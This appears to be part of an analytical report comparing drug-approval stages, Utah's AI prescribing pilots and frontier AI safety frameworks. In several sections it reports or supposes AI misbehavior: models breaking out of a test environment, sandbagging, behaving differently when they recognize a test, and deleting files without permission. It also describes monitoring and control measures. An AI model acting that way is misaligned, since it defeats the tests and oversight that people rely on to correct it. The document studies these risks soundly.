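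The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the results for two of the trial's drugs. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had therefore already worked, as judged by heart rhythm, in everyone who entered the comparison.

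| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

These deaths occurred over an average of only ten months. The organizers stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989, after the monitoring board saw the difference.

Both drugs were already on sale, and doctors had plenty of experience with them, but without a control group they had not noticed the extra deaths. Among 50 such patients, a doctor could expect about two to die within ten months without treatment, and about four to die on the drugs. Because all of these patients had damaged hearts, two more deaths would not have looked unusual.

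Surrogates can be useful despite the CAST result. Lowering blood pressure, for example, does prevent strokes. But a measurement that predicts the outcome very well in untreated people can still mislead about a treatment, because the treatment may affect the outcome by some other route. The two heart drugs suppressed extra beats but could also provoke fatal rhythms.

### What turns up after approval

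Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. A Phase 3 trial that gives the drug to 1,500 of its 3,000 participants would have only a 26% chance of including even one case. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 200 will have liver failure. Trials also tend to leave out people who are very old, pregnant or taking many other medicines, and most end too soon to detect a side effect that takes five years to develop.

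In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and public safety communications. They found 123 of these events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). For those drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

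Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so this does not mean that a third of approvals were mistakes. For most of the other drugs, the FDA evidently thought the benefits still justified the risks once doctors knew about them. But the count includes only harms that somebody reported and the FDA acted on. If a drug caused slightly more heart attacks, doctors might never have connected them to the drug, just as before CAST.

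Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval. Since 1992 the FDA has used this route to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumors shrink. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The argument for accelerated approval is strong, since a patient with a year to live can't wait five years for survival data. But patients may take a toxic and expensive drug that doesn't help them.

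*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one type of cancer and all with more than five years of follow-up. Later trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without evidence of either benefit. Ten were withdrawn, and seven were still undecided.

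A drug may work even when evidence of benefit is missing, and some of the conversions rested on trials showing that the cancer took longer to grow. But once patients are using a drug, both the company and the regulator have reasons to leave it on the market. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An agent given wider permissions provisionally could similarly keep them unless someone has already arranged the study that would justify revoking them.

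### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah is now using a similar sequence of stages for AI systems that prescribe medicines. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules so that a company can try out a product. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on October 5, 2026, in which an AI system prescribes topical acne treatments for adults. Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion, have agreements under which AI renews prescriptions that a clinician wrote.

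| | Physician review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterward | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | Samples |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random samples |
| Doctronic: renewals of about 190 medicines | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 requests | Random samples |

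Accounts of Nolla's stages differ in detail. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, reviews take place at least weekly in the second stage, and a 10% sample is reviewed each month after that. It adds that physicians will keep reviewing every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician, daily reviews and then weekly samples.

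To move up a stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval and must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state requires higher agreement from Legion, over 98% in the first stage and over 99% in the second, according to a Utah Department of Commerce summary. These are mostly observed-behavior gates because the patients are real, but the rules about who reviews what are process gates.

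#### What 100 and 500 cases can show

A test on 100 patients is enough to catch a system that is badly wrong. If physicians would reject one in five of its prescriptions in the long run, it has almost no chance of reaching 95% agreement. The test is much worse at catching a system that falls slightly short. If physicians would reject 7% of its prescriptions, it still has about a 29% chance of passing.

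These patient numbers are far too small to reliably detect rare harm. If the AI's prescriptions caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none among 500. By a common rule of thumb, even seeing no serious reactions in 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of about one in 170. The later samples can also miss problems. If the AI wrote five unsuitable prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, though side effects might still reveal some of them.

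How much this matters depends on the medicine. Nolla's system chooses among preapproved treatments for mild to moderate acne, so most of its mistakes should be minor and reversible, and 100 patients may be a reasonable start. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Doctronic's list is riskier because it includes blood thinners, which can be dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. Several medicines, including a drug for irregular heartbeats, have already come off that list because of safety concerns.

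#### Agreement is a surrogate endpoint

Nolla's 95% and Legion's 98% measure how often a physician agrees with the AI, not whether the patient gets better. Agreement is quick to measure, and low agreement would be a good reason to stop, but high agreement is harder to interpret because the physician and the AI may miss the same thing. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in public materials to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results. If the reviewing physician sees only what the AI collected, the two could agree on a decision that the patient's latest blood test would have changed.

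Critics of the renewal pilots also worry that worsening conditions will go unnoticed, a harm that agreement rates are unlikely to measure. Utah's medical licensing board argued, in a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The American College of Physicians similarly argued that a refill request can be an opportunity to spot a worsening condition. A patient who renews by phone for three years may lose that opportunity even if every renewal is correct.

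The state replies in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that in many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of ordinary renewal requests and gives each a limited look, though it concedes that national data on this are limited. Both sides could be right about different clinics. To settle the question, Utah would need a control group. It could, for instance, randomly assign requests to the AI or the usual queue, then compare hospital visits a year later. The pilots' agreement targets instead compare the AI's decision with a physician's decision about the same patient.

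#### What Doctronic's first nine months showed

Doctronic's early results show how hard this kind of record can be to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company, before the pilot had produced much data, said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company has since reported 97% for its results. If both figures measured the same thing, disagreement nearly quadrupled, but the company may have counted different kinds of cases.

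In October, the public radio station KUER published data, summarized by Nonalgorithmic, on 2,317 refill requests from January through September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, has said that Doctronic was too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Caution protects patients, but it also means the AI probably completed the easy cases, and a good record on those would be weak evidence of how it would do with the rest.

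Reviewers flagged 13 renewals in which both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That is about 0.6% of all requests and would be more than 2% of those the AI completed, but the rate should be calculated from the number the physicians reviewed. The company reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* likewise recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, but said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

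Utah and drug developers both look at safety first, but drug developers have to show a benefit before a drug goes on sale. In Utah, the AI could reach the stage with the least supervision before anyone knows whether patients are better off.

#### Who checks the physicians?

Utah judges the AI against the physicians' answers, so it matters whether the physicians are paying attention. The published targets for Nolla and Legion measure the AI's performance but not the reviewers', which a seeded-error test would measure. If a reviewer approved everything without reading it, the AI would score 100% agreement and move to the next stage.

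If two physicians do review each of Nolla's first prescriptions independently, the state could see how often they disagree with each other and notice if one never objects while the other sometimes does. It could also tell whether 95% agreement with the AI is a demanding target. If two dermatologists choose the same acne treatment only 90% of the time, 95% agreement with the AI might mean that they are deferring to it.

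Doctronic's procedure has a related gap. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reviewers in the first phase re-examine cases in which the AI and the physician disagreed and score the risk of each. This is sensible, but it misses errors the physician approved, because those count as agreements. Also reviewing a random sample of agreements would take little extra work and would test both the AI and the physician.

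Company reviewers are also less independent than a drug trial's monitoring board. Doctronic's own physicians review its first cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, is also on the physician team that oversees its pilot. They know the system well, but their employer benefits if it advances. Utah has taken some steps to address this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors vetted by the office to receive data. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's results. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reported in October that the state was bringing in outside evaluators.

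The state has the power to stop the pilots. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked it to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill before it went out, and noted that the board's role is advisory. Physician review was a fair answer for the first phase, if the physicians were reviewing carefully, but it offers no reassurance about the later phases. Monitoring boards in drug trials are usually advisory too, but they see the results for each group at planned intervals. The licensing board was objecting to the pilot's design, and the state, in its letter, invited the board to review data as they became available.

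Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, notes that the FDA does not currently oversee Doctronic's pilot, and quotes an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* arguing that the system should probably count as a medical device. If the FDA agreed, Doctronic might have to meet federal requirements that Utah cannot waive. For some devices, these include human factors tests, which check whether people can use the device safely.

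### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A tablet sold five years after a trial contains the same active ingredient as those tested. If the manufacturer changes how it makes the drug, it has to show that the new version is comparable. An AI service can change overnight if the company replaces the underlying model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to a new source of records. The results from the first 500 patients may then no longer apply.

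Under guidance the FDA issued in December 2024, a manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits changes that the manufacturer foresees and controls, so it is less helpful to a company that uses another developer's model, which that developer may update or retire at any time.

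A drug also acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, although patients and doctors do react to being studied, which is why trials hide who is getting the placebo. An AI model, by contrast, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case its behavior under review would be a poor guide to its behavior afterward. One precaution for a prescribing system is to give it identical information whether or not a physician will check its decision.

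People who use the system can also adapt. A patient who learns that reporting dizziness sends the request to a doctor and delays the medicine by two days may not mention dizziness next time. The AI's decisions would look as good as before given what patients reported, but those reports would be less complete.

A drug's side effects usually appear in scattered patients over months or years, whereas a faulty software update can affect every patient who makes a request that day. But software is easier to test in one respect, because a company can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and compare their answers patient by patient. A drug trial can't give the same person both the drug and the placebo at the same time.

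## What do frontier AI safety frameworks require before a model is deployed?

In the United States, a company can release a new AI model without any agency's approval. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, have mostly written their own conditions for release. They publish these in safety frameworks, policies that describe what safeguards different AI capabilities call for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have a framework, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia.

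Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic method. The developer names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability or comes close, the developer adds safeguards, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is mainly a process gate, because most of the evidence comes from tests and reviews that the developer arranges.

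The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that call for safeguards | Help with chemical or biological weapons, capacity for sabotage by the AI itself, automation of AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Set levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, or of capacity to evade oversight |
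| Evidence | A Risk Report covering tests, safeguards and whether the benefits justify the risks | Reports on the model's capabilities and on the safeguards | "Early warning" tests, plus a written safety case at the critical levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Internal deployment | Covered for the riskiest models, often after use has begun | Covered at the Critical level, where safeguards must be in place during development | Covered for high-risk uses, but not for misuse risks |

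Internal deployment is when a developer uses a model for its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. It matters because an agent that writes training code inside an AI company could do serious damage even if no customer ever uses it.

### OpenAI and the first Critical model

If an OpenAI model reaches the High level, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must sufficiently reduce those risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy, and the company's leadership decides.

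*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes its attention to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) during internal deployment. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. The framework's word "sufficiently" could mean one chance of failure in a hundred or one in a million. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI puts sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, in a separate category for risks it does not yet know how to measure well. If a model did sandbag, the tests for every other risk would be less reliable.

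The Critical level was first applied on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed this. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to early evidence about Astra and to a recent incident in which its models broke out of a test environment. OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behavior. It also kept many Astra workloads off until it could move them into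 more secure environments.

OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

These steps were expensive, so the framework evidently affects what OpenAI does. It is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the Critical label and how much to the incident, which would have been embarrassing under any policy. The label does not prohibit a release. By mid-November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had ranked a public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

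OpenAI says it will revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which carries out the framework. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind and the problem of updates

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level. The company must fully assess a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, but can make exceptions for low-risk deployments, such as a trial with a few trusted testers.

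Later versions need another full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for safety. Google compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed. If it compared each version only with the one before, several small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering an assessment.

Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, only when it releases a model externally. That is reasonable if outsiders are the main threat, but it leaves the risk of a malicious employee to other controls. For risks from automated AI research and misalignment, Google also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployment, and it decides which uses count as high-risk.

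The framework also uses some observed behavior. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were. To judge whether a model can automate AI research, Google can look at whether its own research has sped up. But unlike Utah's targets for Nolla, the framework doesn't set a number of incidents that would hold back a release.

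Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if equally capable models from other companies are already public with few safeguards. OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This reasoning may be correct for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

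*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework, describes the latest version as an improvement but its new governance section as thin and its outside accountability as limited. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgment.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow the industry recommendations but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

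Anthropic's main evidence is now the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The report must describe the tests and safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

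If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For a significantly riskier internal model, it must do so within 30 days of recognizing the risk. For example, if it starts using such a model on September 1 and recognizes the risk on September 20, the analysis is due by October 20, seven weeks after use began. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must then assess whether the decision to deploy the model internally still seems reasonable.

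Anthropic's published policy does not require a public report before internal deployment, so in this respect a Risk Report is closer to a regular audit than to a gate. Anthropic may well review a model privately before its staff use it, since the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant deployment decisions.

There is a case for this schedule. When Anthropic relaxed its testing timetable in 2024, it explained that assessments every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Readers might also pay little attention to reports if every small update required one. But models now improve quickly, so a report can be out of date well before the next one appears.

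#### Who decides, and who checks?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This requirement is a safeguard against that argument, which Google and OpenAI also allow.

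Anthropic's chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety, unlike a drug trial's monitoring board. The policy gives some protection against a bad decision by requiring that at least 200 employees receive the complete report and by letting staff report violations anonymously.

About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that a report was on time, that both executives approved it and that the company disclosed every redaction, even if the report's conclusion about risk was wrong. The fish-plant inspections that covered only paperwork had the same weakness.

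The policy requires outside experts to review the substance of a report when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

### A threshold that expectation can meet

The automated research threshold is meant to detect AI that is dramatically speeding up the development of more AI. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross it if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

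Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and the methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which the company would need to achieve in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because research also depends on things like computing power.

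Anthropic narrowed this definition on July 8, 2026. The threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress at its old speed, even if progress would have slowed by half without them. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate. This makes sense for a threshold intended to detect runaway acceleration, but the company would still depend on AI for half of its progress and would have to rely on its other safeguards to ensure the AI's work was sound.

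#### What the August report disclosed

Anthropic's next Risk Report appeared in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible.

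METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in such estimates, so the public wording was defensible but left out the most useful information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

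METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's main index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

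METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually thorough outside study, but the data could not show whether the company's acceleration was above or below a factor of two. Most readers also cannot check METR's reasoning because, according to the evaluators, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was trying to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

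#### What changed when Anthropic crossed it

On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Including expectation makes the threshold stricter, because the company can reach it before the data are conclusive. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a rule based only on observation might have taken many more months to trigger. But expectation is a judgment, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that a company should have expected an acceleration sooner.

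Crossing the threshold mainly triggers more work, including ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development and outside review of Risk Reports. It did not stop any model from being used. The policy is somewhat unclear about what happens when the company announces that it has crossed the threshold based only on what it expects of future models. Reviews are mandatory for a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold, and it is debatable whether any existing model would qualify in that case.

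### The argument over version 3

Anthropic defends the weaker commitment mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to another.

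Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can raise standards by example. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and writes that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. He also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

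Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so copying them would not solve the problem. He agrees that careful work can make AI much less risky, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

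Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic's remaining commitments would ever apply. The policy requires the company to delay development if necessary when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must also delay if it falls short of its competitors on safety and there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks. But Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so the first commitment will seldom apply. The second does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless, so neither requires a delay in the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless company.

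Anthropic does say in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in 2026 it held models back without being required to. These decisions are some evidence that a flexible policy can still restrain a developer. A critic could fairly answer that the company can abandon voluntary restraint when it would lose more by continuing.

### Who gets the model first?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was worried about the model's ability to hack. Those organizations used the model to secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Amodei wrote that the model showed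 that AI is a tool of national strategic consequence.

OpenAI and Google both have a capability threshold for hacking, but Anthropic's policy does not, even in the July version. Yet Anthropic's best-known decision to restrict a model concerned hacking. This favors leaving room for judgment and suggests that Anthropic's list of thresholds is incomplete.

The restricted release resembled a canary release, which works best when the first users are similar to later ones. But the organizations in Anthropic's program wanted to repair software, while Anthropic was worried about people who wanted to break into it. Months of good conduct by the first group would be almost no evidence of how the second would behave or whether the safeguards could stop them. CrowdStrike's four successful releases were uninformative for the same reason.

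The restriction could still be useful because it gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, and it let Anthropic see how the model itself behaved during real security work. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That release relied more on the safeguards, which Anthropic could test by trying to defeat them, than on the first users' good record.

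### What did Anthropic pause in November 2026?

Amodei's essay, published on November 30, describes three separate delays, which news reports sometimes combined. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) connects the six-week delay to a model's public release, but quotes a passage that sets no fixed length for the pause on releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) makes clear that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

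| What Anthropic delayed | Why | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | The company wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Completion of that work, with limited use in the meantime |
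| Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | It wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | Satisfactory progress, to be judged in January |

The pause on general releases is a process gate. Anthropic found that a safeguard fell short of its standard and held back the models that depended on it. The pause ends when the classifiers are good enough, not after a period of good behavior. That is an appropriate test for preventing misuse, because a month without incidents might only mean that no capable attacker had tried. Outsiders would find the gate more convincing if they knew what score the classifiers must reach and who would check it.

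Anthropic relied more on observation when it delayed internal deployment, since it allowed limited use while it continued testing. The delay is also the clearest example of the company treating internal use of a model as potentially harmful.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss.

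Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both views can be right, since a delay can reduce a company's commercial lead without doing much to slow AI development. If the purpose is to improve security before training a model worth stealing, whether security is better in January is a better measure than how many days capabilities are delayed.

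### A record of misbehavior

Developers collect a lot of information about their agents before any customer uses them. The Next Web reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. An agent that does this much work with access to real systems leaves a record of its behavior that no set of test questions can match.

In October 2026, METR proposed a survey of models' misbehavior across training, testing and internal use. Such a survey would bring the frameworks closer to an observed-behavior gate. For example, a developer might find that an agent had deleted files without permission four times during training, never in formal tests and twice while working for staff. The developer could then see that the tests had missed this behavior, perhaps because the agent could recognize when it was being tested.

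Such a survey can include only what somebody recorded. OpenAI has acknowledged that until the summer of 2026, it did not monitor all the training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. It focused on the work it considered riskiest, which is sensible when monitoring is expensive, but incidents elsewhere could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to log all of its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, which would give a survey better records to draw on.

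Outsiders also need access to the record. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it but are unlikely to discover an incident it leaves out. Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", which should make omissions easier to find.

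A survey is a gate only if its results can change a decision, which requires the developer to specify in advance what kind and amount of misbehavior would delay a model. None of the three frameworks sets such a limit.

### What laws and official commitments add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

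The law therefore makes some promises enforceable, but the developer still writes them. Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for its legal obligations in California and Europe. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those obligations.

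The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign it agree to maintain a safety framework and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the European market. They also agree to monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The pre-release report is closer to a true gate than a report published every three to six months.

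The AI Act also has stronger penalties. The Next Web (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

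Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The auditors' value will also depend on whether they examine how models have behaved or only whether the company followed its procedures, which is all that Anthropic's annual review checks.

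Amodei wants the law to go further than his company's policy. He proposes that developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and that the government be able to block either step or a public release. He would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. An official with that power would have the same difficulty as METR, whose best estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9 when the threshold was 2.

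## Can an agent behave well in tests or early use and badly later?

The frontier developers' safety frameworks depend mostly on tests, but an agent that does well in a test may do badly afterward for three reasons. The test may leave out situations that come up in real use. The agent may be unreliable, handling a case correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Or the agent may behave differently when there are signs that it is in a test or that little is at stake.

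The retailer's refund agent could fail in any of these ways. It might make a mistake the first time a customer's neighbor returns the parcel. It might accept the same forged receipt one time in six. Or it might be strict with requests that look invented, such as one from "Jane Doe" of "123 Main Street", and lenient with real ones. More varied test cases would help catch the first failure, repeated runs the second, and more realistic requests the third.

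### Getting the same task right every time

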